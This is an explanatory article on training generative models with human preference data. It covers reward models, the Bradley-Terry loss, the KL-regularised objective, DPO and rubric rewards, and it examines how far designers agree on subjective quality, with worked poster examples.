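# Training models on subjective quality with human feedback: reward models, actor-critic reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation

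## What does it mean to train a model on subjective quality?

A quality of a generative model's output is subjective when people have to judge it because there is no correct answer to compare the output with. Examples include whether a poster is handsome, whether a web page is pleasant to look at, and whether a short story is moving. Training a model on subjective quality means collecting people's judgements, usually as choices between two outputs, and adjusting the model until it more often produces what people choose.

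There are two main ways to train a model on subjective quality. Two-stage training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model that scores outputs roughly as people would, then trains the generator to produce outputs that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator directly on people's choices between outputs, without a separate reward model.

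### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

A task has a checkable answer when a program can decide whether the output is right, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known result or by running a piece of code against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that with such a check, nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. The model makes its own attempts, the program grades them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, or learning from trial and reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) credits it with much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning.

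A short story has no right answer for a program to check. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, call a task non-verifiable when its criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics and creativity. The reward for such a task has to come from human feedback, from a model that has learned people's preferences, or from another language model's annotations. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates subjective quality with two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one in tidy rhyming couplets and the other in looser verse. The question of which poem is better has no right answer, unlike the question of who is president of the United States.

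Most real tasks combine qualities that a program can check with qualities that need judgement. A program can check that a poster has the right date on it, or that a web page loads. *Aligning Autoresearch* added rewards computed by code for surface features of writing, such as sentence length and the use of semicolons. The model's text moved back towards human habits on those features, but the scores a judge model gave the writing did not change. It is therefore worth checking what can be checked, but good writing is still a separate target. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, adds that writing can also be hard to check because a prompt may impose many requirements at once, which a single right-or-wrong verdict cannot separate.

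### Why imitating good examples is not enough

Most training recipes begin by collecting good examples, such as posters or stories, and training the model to imitate them. For text, this imitation training, called supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model so that each token (a word or piece of a word) in a good example becomes more probable given what came before.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give three reasons why imitation falls short. It does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to copy every example, including weak ones. Finally, the model continues human text in training but its own text in use, so it can drift into situations that no example covered.

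"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested training on human comparisons, using summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), trained this way, wrote summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. With length held constant, the preference fell by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

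People can sometimes recognise the behaviour they want without being able to demonstrate it, which leaves a model nothing to imitate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted methods for such tasks. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. The same problem often arises with taste. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people have visual preferences they struggle to put into words. Its system shows users sets of images to choose from and writes the prompt from their choices. In a study with 128 participants, people rated the resulting images as 19.8% closer to what they had wanted than images from prompts written by hand. The system doesn't change the image generator,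 so the study supports only the narrower point that choosing is easier than describing.

Comparisons also provide information that examples of acceptable outputs lack. As Lambert points out, they show the model which of two whole outputs is better, and so also what to avoid.

### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a jazz club asks an image model for a concert poster. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model can produce only three posters, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

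Those three numbers are the model's policy for this prompt. A policy is the generating model treated as a probability distribution over outputs, written π(y|x), the probability of output y given prompt x. For a language model, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the output's successive tokens (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*).

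Preference training changes the policy. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before that training, so its probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A preference pair consists of two outputs for one prompt and a label marking which one a person preferred. If someone sees A and C and picks C, the record contains the prompt, C as the winner and A as the loser. It doesn't show how much better C was, or whether C was any good, since the person may have picked the better of two poor posters.

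Offline training uses a fixed set of judged outputs, while online training keeps collecting judgements of new outputs from the current policy. The difference can matter a great deal. When Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared offline and online training for language models. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the online model's output 71% of the time. For continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, they preferred the two about equally, perhaps because these tasks needed so little data.

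Researchers use "online" and "offline" differently. Winata and colleagues class two-stage training as online because it always draws fresh outputs from the policy and has the reward model score them. Ziegler and colleagues call a run of the same method offline if people gave all their judgements beforehand.

### The shared objective

Both routes aim at the same goal, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from the earlier work on RLHF. Find the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

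E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how good output y is as a response to prompt x. E is the expected value, the average reward over prompts and over outputs drawn from the policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model rarely produced. The number β (beta) sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model even when moving away would increase the reward. The whole second term is called the KL penalty.

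Although training is meant to change the policy, it includes a penalty for changing, for which Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons. A reward model is accurate only for outputs like the ones people judged, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy might settle on a single high-scoring output. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, where people judged only the style of the text, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

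Mittal and colleagues note that training on checkable tasks often sets the penalty weight β to zero, and that interest in the penalty has been greatest for non-verifiable tasks. That makes sense because a program that checks sums stays accurate however strange the model's working becomes, whereas a learned score for beauty can be badly wrong about a kind of poster that nobody has judged.

The objective has an exact solution. The ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times an exponential of its reward:

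π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the products over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The policy doesn't affect the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no policy does better than π*.

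In this example, the three posters have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The true scores measure how much people like each poster, though in practice nobody can observe them.

| Poster | Reference probability | True score | e to the score | Product | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

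The products sum to 2.79, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. C goes from the rarest poster to the most common, but A still appears about one time in six. The ideal policy reaches an objective value of about 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the unchanged model. Producing C every time earns the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39.

Changing β changes the ideal probabilities. They are about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80 when β is 0.5, and 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26 when it is 5, which is close to where the model began. With no penalty, the best policy is to produce C every time. For any β above zero, the ideal policy only reweights posters the reference model could already produce, so a poster with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability.

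This calculation takes about a minute with three posters. For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text or image, which would take far too much computation, and the scores are unknown anyway. The training methods therefore approximate the ideal policy from people's choices alone.

### A short history

Learning from human signals began with robots and simple games. In 2009 Knox and Stone published TAMER, in which a person rates an agent's actions and the agent fits a model of those ratings, according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021). In 2011 Pilarski and colleagues controlled a simulated prosthetic arm with actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one component acts and a second predicts the expected reward. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the system learned only from rewards given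 by a person.

Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks in 2017. They asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, because they had found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues changed a language model's style with only 5,000 comparisons, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained models to write summaries. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to many kinds of requests, including requests for short stories, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the outputs of their model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model had also learned from human demonstrations, so the comparisons were not the only reason for the improvement. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in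 much the same way later that year.

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in May 2023. According to Lambert, influential models trained with it didn't appear until that autumn, after developers had found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training).

Researchers also began training image generators on human feedback in 2023. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) used good-or-bad ratings, mainly to make images match their prompts, and suggested rankings for more artistic requests. In April, *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) introduced what it describes as the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image preferences, built on about 137,000 comparisons. Commercial services such as Midjourney now show users several images per request and, according to Lambert, use their choices for further training.

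### The two routes from judgements to a trained model

Two-stage training: people compare outputs → preference pairs → a reward model learns to score outputs → the policy produces new outputs and the reward model scores them → reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, less the KL penalty → trained model

Direct preference optimisation: people compare outputs → preference pairs → training raises the policy's probability of each winner relative to its loser, measured against the reference model → trained model

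## How does a reward model turn choices into a score?

A reward model is a neural network that turns a prompt and one output into a single score. It usually learns from preference pairs, which contain no scores, so training has to find scores that would explain people's choices.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring output y₁ to output y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

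P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The logistic function σ turns any gap d into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a larger gap gives a probability closer to 1. The jazz club's three posters had true scores of 0, 1 and 2, which give these probabilities:

| Choice | Gap in score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 0.73 |
| C over B | 1 | 0.73 |
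| C over A | 2 | 0.88 |

C is the best poster, but about one person in eight will still pick A over it.

In training, the network scores the winner of a preference pair, then scores the loser with the same weights. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

L = −log σ( r_winner − r_loser )

Suppose the network already gives the posters their true scores. The loss is 0.13 if someone picks C over A and 2.13 if someone picks A over C, because the model gave the second choice a probability of only 0.12. Less likely choices also move the scores more. The push on the gap between the scores is one minus the probability of the choice, so each vote for C widens the gap with a push of 0.12 and each vote for A narrows it with a push of 0.88. When 88% of people pick C, the pushes cancel out and the gap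 stays at 2. Training therefore settles where the predicted share of votes matches the real one.

The choices determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Scores of 10, 11 and 12 would give the posters the same probabilities as 0, 1 and 2. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the ideal policy either, because it multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, which Z(x) divides out. Scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. If a jazz poster scores 7 and a bakery's logo scores 5, the poster isn't necessarily better, because nobody compared the two.

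The size of the gaps between scores matters. Doubling the scores to 0, 2 and 4 would raise the probability of C over A from 0.88 to 0.98. But a gap measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much they care. If everyone finds C slightly nicer than A, the gap will be large.

Papers describe this loss in different ways. Several well-known image scorers use losses that their developers present as a divergence between predicted and actual preferences, but *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that these reduce to the same formula. *UIClip* (2024), which introduced a scorer for user interfaces, also uses a loss of this form and calls it "pairwise contrastive".

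### Margins, strength of preference and split votes

One alternative is the hinge loss, which asks only that the winner beat the loser by some margin m:

L = max( 0, m − (s_chosen − s_rejected) )

Here s is the score. Once the gap reaches m, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on training. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) used a loss of this kind to learn from designers' judgements of app screens. The drawback of the hinge loss is that it discards information about the size of the majority. The gap that minimises the average hinge loss is m whether 60% or 95% of people prefer B to A, whereas the logistic loss would give gaps of 0.41 and 2.94 respectively.

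A person can also report how strong a preference is, for example "slightly better" or "much better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) generalises the Bradley-Terry approach to such labels. It assumes that the labels are right on average across people, even if individuals are wrong. Its analysis suggests that finer labels make the reward model easier to learn. The analysis also extends to the hinge loss and DPO.

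When several people judge the same pair, their votes provide a similar kind of graded label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label p as the share of raters who preferred the first output. The logistic loss extends naturally to any label between 0 and 1, whether it comes from a vote or from a scale of strength:

L = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

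Here d is the score of the first output minus the score of the second. When p is 1, this reduces to the ordinary loss.

Suppose five designers split 3 to 2 in favour of poster B over poster A. The soft label is 0.6, and the best-fitting score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A hard label records only that B won, just as it would for a unanimous panel, so training keeps widening the gap well past 0.41.

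The hard label may also be wrong. If 60% of all designers prefer B, a majority of a random panel of five will still prefer A about 32% of the time. Across many such pairs, the majority label will be the more popular poster 68% of the time, so a model trained on these labels would learn a score gap of 0.77, nearly twice the right size.

This matters because close votes are common. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of professional designers' preferences, 46.6% of comparisons split 3 to 2. Collapsing the panel's votes into one verdict causes the damage. Keeping all five votes in the training data as separate pairs, three for B and two for A, avoids it, because the losses then add up to exactly five times the soft-label loss. *UIClip* relies on something similar. The same screenshot could win one comparison and lose another, and with repeated training its score came to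 reflect the proportion of comparisons it won.

Developers disagree about what to do with contested pairs. Zhu and colleagues trained on vote shares but gave more weight to pairs on which the panel agreed. Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgements for each new pair and kept for training only the pairs with an agreement score of at least 95%. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves the model with few examples in which the choice was close.

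Ma and colleagues also account for uncertainty in the scores. For each image, their network returns the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve instead of a single score. The predicted probability is the average of σ(r₁ − r₂) over the two curves. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0, the image with the higher mean has a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If both standard deviations are 2, that probability falls to about 0.62. The network can therefore predict a less certain choice without giving both images the same score.

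### Language and vision-language models with a scoring head

The most common design for text starts from a trained language model. The model takes the prompt and the output as input, and its last layer produces a list of numbers summarising them. A language model normally uses these numbers to predict the next token. In a reward model, a linear layer instead multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this design and proposes an alternative that keeps the language model's usual output layer and returns a probability for each of several ratings.

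A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, can also be used this way. In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a poster scorer from such a model with 8 billion parameters, replacing its last layer with a small two-layer network. A second copy of the model writes an analysis of the poster's basic visual quality, signs of AI generation, text accuracy, fit to the prompt and beauty, and the scorer reads this analysis along with the image. The scorer learned from about 70,000 poster preferences, all from AI models, and 100,000 human comparisons of images in general. When four human experts checked a sample of the poster preferences, at least three agreed with the AI models' choice 78.6% of the time.

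### Scorers built on image-text encoders

Many older image scorers build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Multiplying the matching entries of the two embeddings and adding up the results gives their dot product, which measures how well the image fits the text. Training on preferences adjusts CLIP so that the images people choose get higher scores.

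| Scorer | Year | Built on | Learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 2022 | CLIP's image encoder | Ratings of single images |
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP, another image-text model | About 137,000 comparisons |
| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP | About 584,000 choices by people generating images |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | CLIP | About 798,000 comparisons |
| UIClip | 2024 | CLIP | Deliberately damaged web pages, then 618 designer comparisons |
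| HPSv3 | 2025 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | About 1.5 million comparisons from several sources |

The LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it would give a good picture of a horse the same score whether the prompt was for a horse or a teapot. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on a vision-language model with a scoring head, rather than on CLIP or BLIP, because they thought those two captured too little of what is in an image.

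*UIClip* adapts a model that matches images with text to score design quality. Its developers took screenshots of web pages and made damaged copies, for example by swapping the colours or fonts. They included "well-designed" in the captions of the originals and "poor design" in those of the damaged copies. UIClip scores a new screen by measuring how well it matches a description of that screen beginning with "well-designed". The score therefore reflects both design quality and how well the screen fits its purpose.

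*DesignTaste* (2026), which compares generated designs with award-winning ones, notes that the overall scores from ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 predict which image people prefer but don't rate the idea, the layout or any other aspect separately. A low score therefore doesn't show a developer what to fix.

### Generative reward models

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, usually on which of two outputs is better. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built one for stories. It reads the characters, the plot so far, an outline and two possible continuations. It then writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, and picks the better continuation.

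The training began with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had judged. The screenwriters gave only their choices, so Li and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the reasons. Language models often favour whichever text comes first, so the researchers asked Gemini for a verdict on each pair twice, once with the stories in each order. They kept an example only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, which left about 1,400. Their own model first learned to imitate these examples. It then trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs that several AI models agreed about, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Only the verdicts were checked against the screenwriters' choices, so a plausible analysis doesn't prove that the model chose the story for the reasons it gives.

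In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have their model write criteria to suit the prompt before it compares two texts. A scary story might need atmosphere and a plot twist, while a greeting card might need warmth and brevity. The researchers argue that comparing two texts is more reliable than giving each a mark, because "8 out of 10" has no fixed meaning without something to compare it with.

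But training a writer requires a number for each text, and a comparison produces only a winner. Wei and colleagues compare each output with one randomly chosen alternative from the same prompt, and give it +2 for winning and −2 for losing. This needs only one comparison per output, but the reward is crude. With the three posters and a judge that always picks the better one, B would earn +2 against A and −2 against C, so its reward would depend on which poster was chosen for the comparison.

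Other designs get a score directly from a generative model. Some have the model write the score as text, but Lai and colleagues found that one such model often gave different posters the same score, which made it useless for choosing the best of eight. Their own pairwise judge gives its verdict before its reasons, so it can skip the reasons when scoring. The probability of the word "yes" in the verdict provides a finer-grained score.

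### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward replaces one overall impression with a list of yes-or-no criteria. For the jazz poster, these might include whether the band's name is readable and whether the eye goes to one clear focal point. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, ask a vision-language model about each criterion in turn and take the probability p_j that it answers "yes". The reward is a weighted sum:

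r(x, y) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N

The criteria and weights both come from human preferences. A model looks at pairs that people have judged, explains why the winner might have won, and turns the explanations into general criteria. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict people's choices from the differences in the p_j. This is the Bradley-Terry model, except that the score comes from readable criteria instead of a network's hidden numbers. A penalty on the total size of the weights drives the weights of redundant criteria to zero. The system draws new criteria from the pairs whose outcomes it predicts wrongly with the current list, and keeps the best 20 after ten rounds. It fitted the weights to only 256 preference pairs, although the vision-language model that checks the criteria had learned from far more data.

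A weighted sum may be too simple for some kinds of quality. Lai and colleagues argue that a poster's qualities interact too closely for an average to capture them. A misspelt headline can spoil a poster however good its colours are, but in a weighted sum the colours can always make up some of the loss. Their system therefore uses a trained network to turn its written analysis into an overall score.

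### Separate scores for separate qualities

A reward model can also return several scores at once. Zhu and colleagues trained nine small networks on top of one shared encoder, each scoring a different criterion, such as typography or colour harmony.

Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025) did this for creativity in pictures of objects. Their model, *CREward*, gives separate creativity scores for geometry (the object's shape), material (what it seems to be made of) and texture (its surface colours and patterns), plus an overall score. Five people with design training first compared 100 pairs of images for each type of object (chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases). The vision-language model Gemma 3 then labelled 5,000 new pairs. The researchers trained CREward only on Gemma's labels and used the human judgements to test it.

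CREward uses SigLIP, an image encoder whose weights stay fixed, to turn the picture into an embedding. A trained five-layer network then turns the embedding into the four scores. Each score has its own logistic loss, and training excludes ties.

CREward agreed with the human choices on 72% to 77% of pairs, depending on the type of creativity. For texture, its ranking correlated at 0.76 with the average of five people's rankings, while the individual people's rankings correlated with one another at only 0.46 on average. The higher correlation doesn't make CREward a better judge than a person, because an average is less noisy than any one person's ranking and so easier to match.

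People's rankings for overall creativity correlated much more strongly with geometry (0.84) than with texture (0.58), so a generator trained on the overall score alone might learn mainly to make strange shapes. Han and colleagues used the separate scores to tune an image generator towards one type of creativity at a time, though raising one often changed the others. They warn that CREward measures novelty more than value, so it can give a high score to an object that makes little sense. A developer who wants a single reward also still has to decide how much weight to give each score.

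### The cost of scoring during training

A reward model may have to score hundreds of thousands of outputs in one training run, so its running cost matters as well as its quality. Kao and colleagues estimate the arithmetic needed for each image:

| Type of reward model | Model runs per image | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer built on CLIP | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Vision-language reward model | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
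| Rubric with 20 criteria | 20 | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ |

By these figures, a vision-language reward model takes about 160 times as much computation to run as a CLIP scorer, and the rubric takes about 21 times as much as the reward model. Scoring four images for each of 10,000 prompts with the rubric requires 800,000 model runs, though they can be done in parallel. The rubric also saves a lot of work beforehand, because it doesn't require collecting a large preference dataset or training a reward model. Whether that saving outweighs the extra computation depends on how long the generator trains.

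CREward should use an amount of compute much closer to a CLIP scorer's than to a large vision-language model's, because its encoder has 422 million parameters and a single run produces all four scores.

The compute a generative reward model needs is harder to predict, because it grows with the length of the analysis, which the model writes token by token. Comparing every pair of outputs also quickly takes more compute as the number of outputs grows. Kao and colleagues generated 24 images per prompt in their training runs. Scoring them one at a time takes 24 evaluations, but comparing every pair would take 276, or 552 with both orders. Lai and colleagues say this is why pairwise models have seen limited use in reinforcement learning for images. The single random comparison in *UniCreative* brings the number back down to 24, but makes the reward noisier.

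Even a reward model that scores images one at a time can take up much of the hardware. When Lai and colleagues used their poster scorer to train an image generator, they used eight graphics processors for the training and another four for the reward model. They also made a faster version that skips the written analysis. Interface design adds a step, because the generator writes code that a browser has to turn into a screenshot before an image-based model can score it.

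### What the Bradley-Terry model rules out

The Bradley-Terry model places all outputs for a prompt on a single scale from worst to best, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

Cycles can arise even if every person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks the posters A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In *TASTE*, where five designers ranked four designs for each prompt, the majority's preferences contained a cycle for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Random rankings would produce cycles for about 21%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers shared a weak common ordering with a lot of individual noise, which is roughly what the Bradley-Terry model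 assumes.

The model can also fail when there is no cycle. If people choose B over A 73% of the time and C over B 73% of the time, it predicts that they will choose C over A 88% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three results, and training produces a compromise. A judge that compares outputs directly avoids this constraint because its verdicts don't have to follow one order. But those verdicts may then form cycles, which leave a generator trained on them without a consistent target.

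The formula also has no term for the person choosing. The score r(x, y) depends only on the prompt and the output, so it is the same for everyone, and differences between people's choices are treated as chance. Suppose half of the club's audience picks C over A 95% of the time, and the other half picks A over C just as often. The pooled vote is even, so the model gives both posters the same score, as it would if nobody had a preference. More votes from the same mixed audience would only make the estimate of a tie more precise.

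## How far do people agree, and whose taste does the model learn?

The more people agree, the better a single score can serve everyone. In two recent studies, designers who compared the same work picked the same winner about 58% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers disagree about why agreement is so low. Designers may have stable personal tastes, or they may share a weak common standard and apply it inconsistently. The answer affects whether a developer should average people's judgements or train a model for each person.

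### How to measure agreement

Percent agreement is the share of judgements on which two people make the same choice. Suppose two designers each compare the same 100 pairs of the jazz club's posters and pick the same winner in 70 of them. Their percent agreement is 70%, but they would agree on about 50% if each chose by tossing a coin.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

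The two designers disagree on 30% of pairs and would disagree on 50% by chance, so alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 0.4. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs that two people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one designer ranks four posters A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, they agree on four of the six pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. When there are no ties, tau is twice the proportion of pairs they agree on, minus 1, so studies that report tau can easily be compared with studies that report percent agreement.

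### Twenty designers and 600 pairs of app screens

In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers to judge the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated from 100 descriptions. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.25.

The designers also marked each winner as "better" or "much better". They agreed much less about this, with an alpha of 0.10 for choice and strength combined. One designer picked "much better" in fewer than 1% of judgements and another in more than 90%, so the label meant different things to them.

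*DesignPref* also reports that 28.5% of comparisons had a disagreement rate of 96% or more. This fits a scale on which an even split among the 20 designers counts as 100% and a 12–8 split as 96%. It can't be the raw share of designer pairs who disagreed, because even a 10–10 split puts only 100 of the 190 pairs at odds, or 53%. If the researchers used the rescaled measure, 28.5% of the comparisons split 12–8 or closer, compared with about 74% if every designer had chosen by coin toss.

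Agreement was highest for form screens, at 72%, and between 66% and 68% for lists, diallers and search pages. It was only 54% to 57% for login screens, media players, cameras and pages of legal terms. Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more when a screen has a clear structure and one obvious main action.

Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on the 106 most evenly split pairs. They often cared about the same things but wanted different amounts of them. Some preferred a calm screen with few options, while others wanted more information in view. Some found light colours trustworthy, and others thought dark ones looked more expensive. They also disagreed about decorative images and whether a screen should emphasise one main action or show many features.

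### Nine criteria for graphic design

Zhu and colleagues asked narrower questions. One panel of five designers judged the look of generated designs, and a second panel of five mainly judged how well designs followed a written description. For each criterion, a panel ranked four images for each of 80 prompts. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from existing data on sushi, films and photo-style AI images.

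| What people ranked | Average tau | Approximate agreement on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-style images from four strong generators | 0.30 | 65% |
| Typography: is the requested text there and correct? | 0.22 | 61% |
| Films | 0.22 | 61% |
| Spatial accuracy | 0.18 | 59% |
| Overall preference (both panels) | 0.16 | 58% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 57% |
| Typography: is the lettering well designed? | 0.12 | 56% |
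| Colour harmony | 0.10 | 55% |

Designers agreed about twice as much on whether the typography contained the right words as they did on colour harmony. They agreed hardly more on the quality of the lettering than on colour. Agreement was higher when designers could check a criterion against the prompt than when it depended on taste.

The comparison with food and films is only a rough guide, because agreement also depends on how much the options differ. For example, almost everyone would prefer a finished poster to a blank page. The films and images in these samples may have differed more in quality than the sushi did.

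Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, found that agreement changes during a project. They asked 28 professionals to judge AI outputs at three stages: first ideas, mock-ups and final corrections. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages about 0.2 for five unrelated rankings. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 to 0.44 to 0.55. For landing pages (where visitors arrive on a website), it fell from 0.48 to 0.29, then rose to 0.33.

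The professionals' comments help explain the difference. Typography came up in 3% of comments on first ideas for advertisements, but in about 34% at the final stage, when evaluators were checking details such as contrast. The final landing pages all worked well enough, so the evaluators judged them by personal preference. With about five evaluators for each kind of work, the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits the results on typography, with people agreeing about faults and disagreeing more once the obvious ones are gone.

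Hopkins and colleagues conclude that a model should reliably meet the standards that professionals share, and follow the user's direction where professionals differ. A single score for overall quality can't separate the shared standards from the points on which professionals differ.

### How well can one designer predict the others?

Zhu and colleagues, whose model learns from a panel of five designers, set their human benchmark at 0.741. They describe this as the accuracy of one designer in predicting the majority vote of the other four. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it includes the designer's own vote in the majority that the designer is supposed to predict.

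The effect is large. Five people tossing coins would be unanimous on 6.25% of pairs, split 4–1 on 31.25% and split 3–2 on 62.5%. They would score 0.69 on the formula, so the designers' 0.741 is only about five points better than chance.

A true leave-one-out score removes one designer and compares that person's choice with the majority of the remaining four. The score stays the same for unanimous pairs and 4–1 splits. In a 3–2 split, removing one of the three designers in the majority leaves a 2–2 tie, which counts as half a success. Removing one of the two in the minority leaves a 3–1 majority against that person, which counts as a failure. The average for a 3–2 split is therefore 3/5 × 0.5, or 0.3.

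| Split | Share of pairs | Own vote counted | Against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **All pairs** | | **0.74** | **0.60** |
| Coin tosses | | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A designer's real accuracy in predicting the other four is therefore about 0.60, or 0.64 if ties are left out. The researchers give a second ceiling, 0.767, for a model that gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the rest. This ceiling has the same weakness, since it would again be 0.69 if the designers had chosen by tossing coins.

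By the corrected figure, the small scorer that Zhu and colleagues trained is roughly level with a human designer, not about 13 points short as they concluded. It matched the panel's majority on 61.1% of pairs, better than any existing scorer they tried. The comparison isn't exact, because the scorer had to predict the majority of five people, which is a slightly steadier target than the majority of four. The scorer could still improve a lot, since it got only 65.3% of the unanimous pairs right.

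### Personal taste or noise?

Agreement can be low because each designer has a stable taste and would make the same choices again next week. Peng and colleagues favour this explanation and recommend personal models. Agreement can also be low when everyone has roughly the same weak preferences and each choice includes a lot of chance. Zhu and colleagues favour this explanation and recommend one model for everybody.

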